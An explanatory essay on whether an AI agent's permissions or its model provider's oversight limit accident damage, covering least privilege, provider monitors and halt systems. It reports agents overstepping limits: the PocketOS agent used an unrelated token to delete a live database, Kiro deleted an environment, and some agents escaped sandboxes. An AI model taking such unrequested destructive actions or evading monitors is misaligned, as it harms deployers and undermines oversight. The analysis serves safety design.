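# What limits the damage of an AI agent accident: the agent's permissions or the company that hosts the model

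## Agents, accidents and the three places a limit can sit

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. A coding agent runs commands on a computer, a personal assistant sends and deletes mail, and a wallet agent signs transfers of cryptocurrency. These actions change things outside the conversation, so a mistake can do real damage. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, SaaStr, during a freeze on all changes. The user had told it many times to change nothing without permission, and nobody had attacked it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 publicly reported incidents with real-world harm and found no attacker behind 62 of them.

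People disagree about what limits the damage of an agent accident. One view is that the limit lies in the agent's permissions, meaning everything it can do through its credentials, tools, files and network routes, whether intended or not. An agent that cannot reach a database cannot delete it, whoever runs the model. The other view is that the provider adds a limit of its own, because it can inspect the traffic and cut off an account. The provider is the company that runs the model on its own computers and serves it over an API, an interface through which other programs send requests. On this view, the deployer, the person or organisation that sets the agent to work and gives it access, loses the provider's protection by running a model on their own hardware.

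### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own". A separate piece of software, called the harness, runs the commands the model writes.

The harness first sends the model the user's task and a list of tools, with a description of the input each tool takes. The model replies with ordinary text or with a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its input. The input for the shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer, is a line of text. The harness executes the call and sends the output back in a new request, along with the conversation so far. The model uses the output to generate the next call, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer, reaches a length limit or declines to continue. A session can last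 hundreds of rounds. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for OpenAI's models, with the code executing "on the application side".

The credentials an agent uses belong to the deployer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent on a user's own machine works with that user's privileges, so it can delete whatever the user could delete. The model's request carries no authority until the harness acts on it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a harness for coding agents, argues that the harness is the natural place to govern effects because it performs them, and that it should treat every tool call as an untrusted request.

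### Accidents, misuse and attacks

An agent accident is harm that an agent causes but that neither its user nor an attacker intended. In misuse, the user intends the harm, as when a criminal uses an agent to break into a company's network. In an attack, an outsider turns somebody else's agent against its owner, often by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also treats malicious use and malfunctions as separate classes of risk.

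Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, make a similar distinction among 487 public records, reserving the label "safety failure" for events that no adversary triggered, such as Replit's deletion. They contrast that deletion with an attack researchers demonstrated in June 2025, which used a crafted email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. Nobody documented harm to a customer from that attack.

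The cause matters because a safeguard built for one kind of event can be useless for another. Defences against prompt injection look for injected instructions, and as Wang and colleagues note, an accident contains none. Similarly, a check for a user's criminal purpose finds nothing when the user is honest. The definition does not depend on what went on inside the model. If no person wanted the result, an agent has caused an accident whether it mistook one folder for another or worked around a block to finish its task.

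### How often, how bad, and how bad at most

The dispute over permissions and providers is about the severity of accidents (how much harm each one does), not their frequency (how often they happen). Reachable harm is the largest loss that any sequence of actions open to the agent could cause.

Write $L$ for the loss in one session. Frequency is then the probability $P(L>0)$, and average severity is $E[L \mid L>0]$. The expected loss per session is their product:

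$$E[L] = P(L>0)\times E[L \mid L>0].$$

Reachable harm is the maximum of $L(s)$ over every action sequence $s$ that the permissions allow, regardless of how likely each one is.

Suppose an agent has an accident in one session out of a thousand, at an average cost of 2,000 dollars, and holds credentials for a database worth 5 million dollars. The expected loss is 2 dollars a session. A check that stops nine in ten accidents, regardless of size, cuts the expected loss to 20 cents, but the average accident that gets through still costs 2,000 dollars and the worst one still costs 5 million. Removing the agent's right to delete the database may barely change the number of accidents, but it prevents the 5 million dollar loss. A monitor that halts the agent halfway through a run of deletions doesn't prevent the accident but reduces the loss.

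Much of the available evidence measures how often accidents happen. Wang and colleagues report the share of sessions in which harm occurs, so a session counts once however much damage the agent does. Public catalogues have other gaps. Kumar and colleagues cannot compute a failure rate because nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble, and their sources too often omit the agent's authority, the money lost and whether anyone could reverse the damage. Evidence that a safeguard makes accidents rarer therefore does not show whether it also makes them less damaging.

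### In the weights, around the agent, at the host

One place for a limit is the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds. Developers can train a model to ask before it deletes, or to refuse. This caution remains in the weights whichever computer runs them, but it works only most of the time. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, observe that training a model never to do something gives a statistical guarantee that depends on the inputs and the context. They imagine a monitor that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, which leaves an attacker the remaining 1%. An accident involves no attacker, but an agent that makes many decisions can still hit that 1% by chance. If each risky decision had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure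 in a hundred decisions would be about 63%.

Limits around the agent include its permissions, the harness's own checks, a sandbox (a restricted environment meant to keep the agent from affecting anything outside it) and backups. These vary widely in strength. Many harnesses ask the user to approve an action or compare the text of a command with a list of patterns. Zhong and colleagues explain that text is a poor guide because a rule that blocks the deletion command `rm` doesn't stop a line of Python that deletes the same file. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide to giving Claude a shell, includes a sample check of this kind and calls it "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary". It recommends relying on isolation instead, with the whole session running inside a container or a virtual machine. Isolation protects only what is outside, so the agent can still destroy every writable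 file inside. Backups don't prevent damage, but they make it possible to recover what would otherwise be lost permanently, after a delay.

The remaining place for a limit is the model's host. Provider oversight means the checks a provider runs on model traffic, such as monitoring and classifiers (programs that sort requests and replies into harmless and suspect), as well as suspending accounts and withdrawing models. Christodorescu and colleagues sort defences into a model level, a system level with isolation and access limits, and a user level with approvals and audits. Their scheme has no separate level for the host, but people who think self-hosting gives up a safeguard are in effect arguing that it should.

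### One deletion command under three hosting arrangements

Suppose a deployer asks an agent to free disk space on a company server, and the model proposes `rm -rf /srv/exports/2024`. The command erases a folder and everything in it without a confirmation prompt. The folder is on a shared drive and holds the only copy of a year's customer records, though it looks like old exports. This is the environmental hazard, the feature of the surroundings that makes an ordinary step harmful, and it can't be identified from the command's text alone.

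The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and serves the model over its own API, so the command is generated on the developer's computers. As the provider, the developer has the text before the deployer does. It can run a classifier on the text and withhold the reply, which leaves the harness with no command to run. If the provider sends the reply, the harness applies its filter, may ask for approval, and passes the command to the shell, which deletes the folder. The harness then sends the command's output back to the provider, but that output is empty because `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds.

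A company other than the developer can host a closed model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, serves models from both Anthropic and OpenAI through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS does not share the inputs and outputs it retains with the models' developers, so AWS, as the provider, is the company that can inspect them.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many deployers rent one from a commercial host, and the agent's commands then originate on the host's machines, so the host could still inspect each command before the agent runs it. But hosts may keep little of this traffic. According to Fireworks' *Zero Data Retention*, the company by default holds prompts and outputs for open models only in volatile memory, for the length of the request or a few minutes more, and logs metadata such as the number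 of tokens (the small units of text that a model processes). Its Response API is an exception and stores conversations, including tool calls, for 30 days unless the customer opts out. AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days for OpenAI's closed models but exempts the open-weight gpt-oss models from that rule. A deployer can therefore send every command through an outside company and still have little or no review of what the agent did.

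With self-hosting, the deployer runs the model on hardware they control. The deletion command passes from the model to the harness to the shell. The deployer runs all three, and nobody else sees the command before or after it runs.

An agent can have the same shell, credentials and shared drive whether its model runs locally or in the cloud. Deployers can switch between the two without changing the rest of the agent. *AgBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents on personal devices, for example, uses the same agent loop and tools in isolated containers for both local and cloud models.

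### What a provider can see

A provider sees prompts, tool descriptions, tool calls and whatever text the harness returns, but not the system that the command changes. In the example, it could know that the folder is on a shared drive only if the agent had listed the drives earlier in the conversation. Anthropic receives the description of a deployer's tool and its result but never the code behind it, so it cannot verify what a tool named "tidy up" does. The returned text may also be incomplete, because Anthropic advises deployers to shorten long outputs and remove passwords and other secrets before sending them back.

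A provider's check can save the folder only if it runs before the reply leaves the provider. Much provider oversight works on stored traffic, and AWS describes its own as "automated offline abuse detection". Such a review comes after the deletion, though it might still prevent the next one. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results, but approved customers can have their content left out.

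For customers with zero data retention, meaning that the provider keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request, OpenAI's established checks judge each interaction on its own. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that some risks can develop over a long task, such as an agent continuing to act after someone has told it to stop, and previews a system to find patterns across related interactions. Anthropic began keeping traffic for 30 days with its model Claude Fable 5 because serious misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which also describes a move to keeping logs in the customer's own cloud storage and sending automated alerts to the customer. Anthropic mentions "autonomous misbehavior" too, but the signals it lists are attempts to develop cyber or biological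 weapons capabilities and signs of stolen credentials, and an honest deployer's agent emptying the wrong folder would resemble neither.

Sometimes the provider runs the tools as well as the model, and then it sees far more. Anthropic runs web searches and some code on its own servers. When its coding agent, Claude Code, is used on the web, the session runs in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that the user's login for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, stays outside the sandbox and that outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that logs it. But the protection here comes mostly from the sandbox and from keeping credentials out of the agent's reach, which are limits around the agent that the provider happens to operate.

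### Changing the host usually changes the model

A deployer who leaves a closed model's API normally cannot take the model along, because the developer does not release the weights. Self-hosting therefore usually means using an open-weight model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier on common benchmarks, depending on the capability. The replacement may misread its surroundings more often or have had less training in caution. The deployer can also retrain it, and so controls the first kind of limit, the one in the weights, as well as the others.

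When a deployer switches from a closed model on its developer's API to a different model in its own server room, both the model and the oversight change. If accidents then get worse, the missing oversight is only one possible explanation. To measure the effect of oversight alone, an experimenter would have to run the same open-weight model twice with the same harness and permissions, once behind a host that checks the traffic and once on private hardware. Measuring the model's effect would require swapping the weights while keeping the oversight fixed.

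## The case that permissions set the worst case

When the harness passes on a model's command, the program that receives it, such as a shell, a database or a cloud company's API, checks the credential that comes with it. It normally doesn't check whether a person or a model wrote the command, or which company hosted the model. The same command with the same credential therefore does the same damage no matter who hosts the model.

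Write $S(P)$ for the set of action sequences that the permissions $P$ allow, and $p(s)$ for the probability that the agent carries out the sequence $s$. Reachable harm and expected loss are then

$$R(P)=\max_{s\in S(P)}L(s), \qquad E[L]=\sum_{s\in S(P)}p(s)\,L(s).$$

The choice of model and the provider's checks change $p(s)$, which appears only in the expected loss. An imperfect classifier therefore makes accidents rarer without lowering the largest possible loss, $R(P)$. To lower $R(P)$, the deployer has to take away access, which removes sequences from $S(P)$, or make $L(s)$ smaller, for example by keeping a backup. A provider could in principle remove sequences too, by never returning a deletion command, but then its customers' agents could not delete files when the customers wanted them to.

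### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Security engineers made this argument about ordinary programs in the 1970s. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight design principles for shared computers. One of them, the principle of least privilege, gives every program and user the fewest privileges the job requires. They wrote that this mainly "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". The principle doesn't depend on why a program goes wrong, so it applies equally well to a program whose mistakes nobody can predict.

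Two of their other principles matter for agents. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, held by different people or programs, so that one accident is not enough to cause the loss. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings of where trouble may lie, not as absolute rules.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a program with too much authority destroyed billing records at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The program was a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run. It kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user had no right to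 write to it, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. The code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it and became dangerous when they widened its permissions. He proposed capabilities, unforgeable references that identify a file and carry the right to use it. With them, the compiler would have written debugging output only to a file that the user had the right to overwrite. A coding agent is in the compiler's position when it works on one person's request with a credential created for another purpose.

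### From programs to AI agents

Writers on AI agents have adopted both ideas. A survey, *LLM agents security duality* (2026), describes an agent with tools as a deputy that uses its user's privileges, and warns that broad or long-lived permissions can turn a reasoning error into a high-impact action. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a growing body of work that treats the model as an untrusted, or at best probabilistic, component and relies on isolation and access control outside it.

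Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, apply least privilege to the list of tools that the harness shows the model. An agent asked to summarise an email does not need tools that send, forward or delete messages, and if they are on the list, it can call one by mistake. Their method adds a high-risk tool only when the task requires it and a trusted source, such as the user, has authorised it. On their benchmark, this eliminated the high-risk calls that planted instructions were meant to trigger, and the agents still completed the tasks that needed such tools. The result held for seven models, including the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. The experiment did not directly test accidents or self-hosting, because it used attacks and ran every model on a commercial host. But if the harness enforces the list, an agent also cannot call a missing tool by mistake.

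In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the best-known general statement of this case, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the information to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. For example, a phishing email can look like any other email because the malicious part is the web page it links to, which the model never sees. They conclude that defences against misuse must mainly be outside the model.

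Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the permissions view only partial support. It is mostly about misuse, and they say that the argument applies "less strongly" to other failures, including accidents. One reason is that a criminal can hide the context from the model, while an honest deployer has no reason to, and an agent with a shell can often check what a folder contains before deleting it. They also list being able to monitor queries as a notable potential safety advantage of closed models. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts that many safeguards belong in the system or its setting but argues that some work best in the model, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Neither position conflicts with the claim that permissions set the worst case, since a cautious model makes a harmful sequence of actions less likely but the permissions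 still allow it.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6. By his account, it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

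The agent searched for an API token, a string that programs use as a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. It also gave access to the rest of Railway's API, including the operation `volumeDelete`, and Crane writes that nothing warned him of this when he created it. The agent sent one request with the token and the volume's identifier. Railway's API required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old.

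On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

When Crane later asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had broken a rule against running destructive commands nobody had requested. Crane treats this reply as a confession. Alvim (2026), in *Bad Vibes*, objects that a program can no more confess than "a beetle walking on a keyboard", and accuses Crane of shifting responsibility for his own decisions. The reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, since the model generated it afterwards. The deletion request is much better evidence, and Railway published the same command.

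Crane blamed Cursor for advertising guardrails that failed, but he judged Railway's failings "arguably worse" because they were built into the platform and affected every customer with live data there. The failings he listed were the missing confirmation, the overly powerful tokens and the backups that shared a volume with the data. He left the model's share of the responsibility for a later post. He thinks, much as the security engineers do, that a system prompt (the standing instructions a harness gives a model) is only advisory, so enforcement has to be in the API and its tokens.

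Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that the request carried a valid token and that the agent "got the same answer a CI job would have" (a CI job is an automated script that builds and tests software). Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the API route the agent used deleted volumes immediately. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, this was a failure of complete mediation, because the safeguard covered the dashboard but not that API route.

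Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer tokens for a single workspace or project, which users could narrow further to one environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane's token covered the whole account.

They also differ on what survived. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab says the deletion made backups look unavailable in the dashboard. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was recovered. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), in Tom's Hardware, reported that the restoration was apparently complete and that the publication had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Crane had feared losing three months of records for good,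 but the lasting loss was therefore about three days of disruption and a great deal of manual work. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

### The same deletion with one thing changed

If Crane's token had allowed only domain changes, Railway's API would have refused the deletion, and the agent's mistake would have done no damage unless it found another credential. A token limited to the staging environment would also have protected a volume that belonged only to production, the live system. But it may have been useless for Crane's purpose, since companies mostly attach custom domains to live services. A token limited to the production project would have been enough for the domains but might still have been able to delete the production volume. The narrower tokens in Abdelwahab's list are restricted in where they work, but preventing this accident required a restriction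 on what the token could do.

If the token had been the same but PocketOS had kept a backup from the previous night, stored elsewhere, that Crane could restore himself, the agent would still have deleted the volume. PocketOS would have lost less than a day of bookings, plus the hours the restoration took. Railway's disaster backups eventually served much the same purpose, but Crane could not use them himself, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. If the 48-hour delay had applied to the API, he could have undone the deletion as soon as he noticed it.

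Finally, PocketOS could have kept the original token and backups but replaced Claude with a model on its own hardware. If that model had sent the same request, Railway's API would have received the same token and volume identifier, and PocketOS would have lost the same data. A different model might never have looked for the token, or might have made such guesses more often, so the change could have made the accident more or less likely, but it would not have affected the loss once the request was sent.

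In the real case, a provider could have inspected the traffic, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions one intervening. This shows that using a hosted model doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, though a provider's check might have been able to stop the request. The changes that reliably reduce the loss are to the token, the backups and the delay, and they work equally well with a self-hosted model.

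### Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage

Amazon used the permissions argument to defend its coding agent, Kiro. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro had caused an interruption at AWS the previous December. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter and said the interruption lasted 13 hours. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* relays the central claim, that Kiro had decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working on.

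Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. A misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions that a user or program takes on, could cause the same problem with any developer tool or with a manual change. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting.

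The Decoder cites the newspaper's report, in which a senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention and that the outages were small but "entirely foreseeable". The employee described at least two outages, and the report linked the other to a different Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon says it is entirely false that a second event affected AWS. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error but pointed out that an AI agent made this one.

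Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the configuration. Its explanation of the severity is still plausible, because a role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented this outage whoever was using it. The explanation doesn't settle Gizmodo's objection, which is about whether an engineer working by hand would have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon's remedy was also to limit access. It now requires peer review before anyone gets access to production, which resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's two keys. The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for agents.

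### Reachable access is wider than granted access

The PocketOS agent was supposed to be working in staging, and nobody had intentionally given it access to the production database. But it could read a file containing a token that worked on production. A list of the access Crane had intended would have missed the route the agent took.

Saltzer and Schroeder described the general problem with a question about an imaginary user: "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Someone answering it has to check whether O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara could change who has access, then whether O'Hara could change who may make that change, and so on. For an agent, the calculation starts with the permissions the deployer granted, $P_0$, and repeatedly adds whatever the agent could obtain with the permissions it has so far:

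$$P_{k+1}=P_k\cup \mathrm{Obtainable}(P_k).$$

The process stops when a round adds nothing new, and reachable harm has to be calculated from the final set. In the PocketOS case, $P_0$ included reading the project's files, the next round added the token, and the round after that added every operation the token allowed, including deleting live volumes.

It is difficult to work out which rights an agent could eventually acquire in a real company. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, cites an older result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman that it is generally hard to decide whether a user can eventually acquire a right, unless the designers restrict how rights can change. The set must also include any rights an agent could gain through unknown software flaws, and AI developers' own agents have sometimes found ways out of their sandboxes.

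If permissions include everything an agent can in fact do, the claim that they limit the damage is true by definition, and a deployer learns little from it. The useful claim is that deployers can find out roughly what an agent can do and restrict it. That is plausible for an agent in a container with no network connection and no secrets inside, but much less so for one on a developer's laptop with years of forgotten tokens. The model also matters, because a more capable one may find ways to cause harm that a weaker one would miss. Two agents with identical permissions can therefore differ in how much of the possible damage they are likely to cause.

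### Harmless permissions that combine

Checking permissions one at a time can also miss harm that arises from a sequence of actions. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, describe an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address. The agent has permission to use each tool, so every check passes and the confidential information leaves the organisation. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) gives the example of a calendar assistant that reads a diary, proposes meeting times and sends the proposal. Each step is legitimate, but a message listing every free hour could reveal to a stranger when the owner is away.

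Jiang and colleagues attach a list of permitted destinations to each piece of data. When an agent combines two pieces, the result may go only to destinations on both lists, so a summary can never go anywhere its source document may not. If the document may go to the company's file store and internal wiki, and a customer's note may go to the file store and to that customer, a text that draws on both may go only to the file store. In their tests, this blocked every attack when experts had written the descriptions of the tools and data, but only 27.3% of attacks when the descriptions were naive. They claim protection only for data movements that their software can observe.

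The same problem arises between agents. Suppose one agent can read customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, while another can publish web pages but cannot read the records. Neither can publish a customer's details alone. If both can use a shared folder, the first can leave a file there and the second can publish it, with no attacker involved. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that this can happen whenever a forbidden result requires two capabilities together and different agents hold them. The proof is deliberately simple and needs only three capabilities, the two ingredients and the forbidden result. In the notation used above, if $P_{12}$ is everything the two agents can reach together,

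$$R(P_{12})\ge \max\{R(P_1),R(P_2)\},$$

and the left side can be far larger than the right.

Testing each agent more carefully would not solve this. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no approved list of individual agents can correctly identify which pairs are safe. For example, suppose four agents each hold one item: locked box 1, its key 1, locked box 2, or its key 2. A box is dangerous only together with its own key. Box 1 with key 2 is safe, and so is box 2 with key 1, so all four agents must be on the list. But the list then also approves box 1 with key 1, which is unsafe. A monitor that could read every agent's context would reduce this to the single-agent problem, but in practice the agents may belong to different organisations.

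Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence one another. His map links two agents if the combined reach of their permissions exceeds a threshold set by the organisation, and if they can either exchange messages or one can write to a place the other reads. It also covers an agent that cannot open a sensitive file but can approve somebody else's request to do so. An agent's effective autonomy then includes the actions of every agent it could influence. This is a cautious screening method, and Parisel says a link doesn't prove that one agent could command another. He illustrates the method with a worked example but does not test it on actual accidents.

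Combining agents' permissions increases the harm they could do and makes it harder to calculate, but that harm doesn't depend on who hosts the model. The agents in these examples could pass files and messages to one another just as easily if every model ran on the deployer's own hardware.

Even with a perfect map, an agent could still do harm with the access its job requires. Christodorescu and colleagues consider an agent that a user asks to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Least privilege would let the agent only open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change, and a person or a program has to infer the new ones from a request in ordinary language. The inferred permissions must be broad enough for the agent to do the task, but any access beyond that brings back the risk.

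Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their method does not prevent an agent from giving the wrong input to a tool it may legitimately use. An agent that has to free disk space needs permission to delete files, and it may mistake another folder for old exports and delete it without exceeding that permission. Narrower permissions cannot prevent that loss without also stopping the agent from doing its job, although a second copy of the folder would make it recoverable.

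## The case that provider oversight adds a layer

An agent with permission to delete files can delete the wrong ones, and deployers can also grant permissions by accident. Crane did not know that the token he created for web domains could delete PocketOS's storage, so he had no reason to restrict it or keep it away from the agent. People who value provider oversight argue that someone other than the deployer should also check what the agent does. The provider's staff did not choose the permissions and their software runs on machines separate from the deployer's, so a deployer's mistake with a token does not disable their checks. With self-hosting, nobody outside the deployer's organisation can watch the agent, pause it or correct the model.

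Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models can be "modified arbitrarily, used without oversight, and spread irreversibly". A developer can publish a safety filter alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can easily disable it. They also credit open weights with enabling independent safety research and spreading power more widely. Much of their concern is with people who remove safeguards on purpose. An honest deployer has no motive to do that, but still has to install a filter, keep it running and respond to its alerts, work a provider would otherwise do.

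OpenAI makes a similar case for its own models in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. A summary on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four overlapping protections: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring with a human response. If one fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone who can step in. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring while a model is in development. After release, it relies more on training and classifiers because customers choose their own agents' permissions.

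In its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, hosts, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. A deployer who self-hosts also takes on the host's share of that work. OpenAI sells hosted models, so it benefits if customers believe hosting makes agents safer. Its descriptions of its own checks are still the best evidence of what a provider does, and they show that different checks cover different people.

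### Stopping a task while it runs

A classifier limits an accident most directly by blocking a harmful command before it reaches the agent's harness, but many of the classifiers providers run look only for misuse.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added a check on the agent's own behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes malicious users from misalignment, its term for a model taking unauthorised actions without any malicious user. To address misalignment, classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) gives two examples of what the classifiers look for: opening sensitive information without authorisation and making destructive changes that nobody requested.

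According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the monitor covers all use of Astra with tools outside the company, including by ordinary customers. When it intervenes in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running over the API stops.

OpenAI says the customer system resembles its internal one, which it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In the internal system, small classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running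 the models it covers. By late October, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the internal system had four automated layers, followed by human responders.

Examining the whole sequence matters because many safety controls, as OpenAI observes, check one action at a time. In the PocketOS case, such a control might have detected only a valid token and a valid request. A provider with the full conversation could also see that the agent was working on staging, had taken the token from an unrelated file, and had not been asked to delete anything. The Astra monitor is meant to catch destructive changes that nobody requested, among other things, so it might have stopped this deletion even without information about how Railway stored its backups, which Crane also lacked.

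The monitor would probably help less with the folder of customer records on the shared drive, because deleting it fits the user's request for disk space and nothing in the conversation shows that the folder holds the only copy. Provider monitoring is better suited to catching an agent that exceeds its instructions than one that follows them but misunderstands its surroundings.

The monitor's speed is also uncertain. OpenAI promises to contain misaligned actions rapidly, but neither announcement about Astra gives a response time for customers' tasks or explains whether the monitor finishes checking each command before sending it. At PocketOS, one request did all the damage, so a monitor could have prevented the loss only by checking that request before releasing it. Reacting a minute later could only have stopped further actions.

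OpenAI warns customers that these checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. An agent running over the API may have nobody available to approve the next step. If the monitor stops the agent halfway through moving a database, the deployer may be left with two incomplete copies.

Anthropic has described similar classifiers, which block suspicious tool calls, end the task and alert people. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026), a case study of agents that reached real systems during security tests, lists them among the changes Anthropic made after its own incidents but does not say that they cover customers. The customer safeguards Anthropic described elsewhere look mainly for weapons development and stolen credentials, so OpenAI's Astra monitor is the clearer example of a provider checking customers' agents for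 accidents.

It is much less clear how often these monitors stop real accidents. Neither of OpenAI's Astra announcements gives a count of customer accidents prevented. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented its own agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published by the evaluation group METR, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood in July. OpenAI has since widened coverage to most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

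### The 35-second halt

OpenAI states in *Managing frontier AI risk* that Control Room, a central system for its own research jobs, can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects every research workload that runs a model, including data processing and agents that generate data for training and evaluation.

To halt a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identity to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if Control Room has marked it as stopped. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to remove it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the software refuses requests by default if Control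 Room fails or someone tampers with it. That protection covers all research on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research.

A researcher's program does not need its own way to stop the model, because the software that runs the model does the halting. A provider could in principle halt a customer's agent in the same way, even if the deployer's harness had no way to stop it. But halting the model's output does not cancel commands that the harness has already sent. If an agent has started a script that takes an hour to delete files, the script can keep running after the model has stopped.

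The 35-second limit may not apply to API customers. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI serves customers through a separate, more centralised system, which has its own ways to take a model offline and respond to emergencies. The report gives no time limit for that system.

Even for research jobs, 35 seconds is only the last part of the delay. If $t_{\text{detect}}$ is the time until someone or something raises an alert, $t_{\text{decide}}$ the time until a halt order and $t_{\text{halt}}$ the time the order takes to work, then the agent can continue for

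$$T=t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{halt}}.$$

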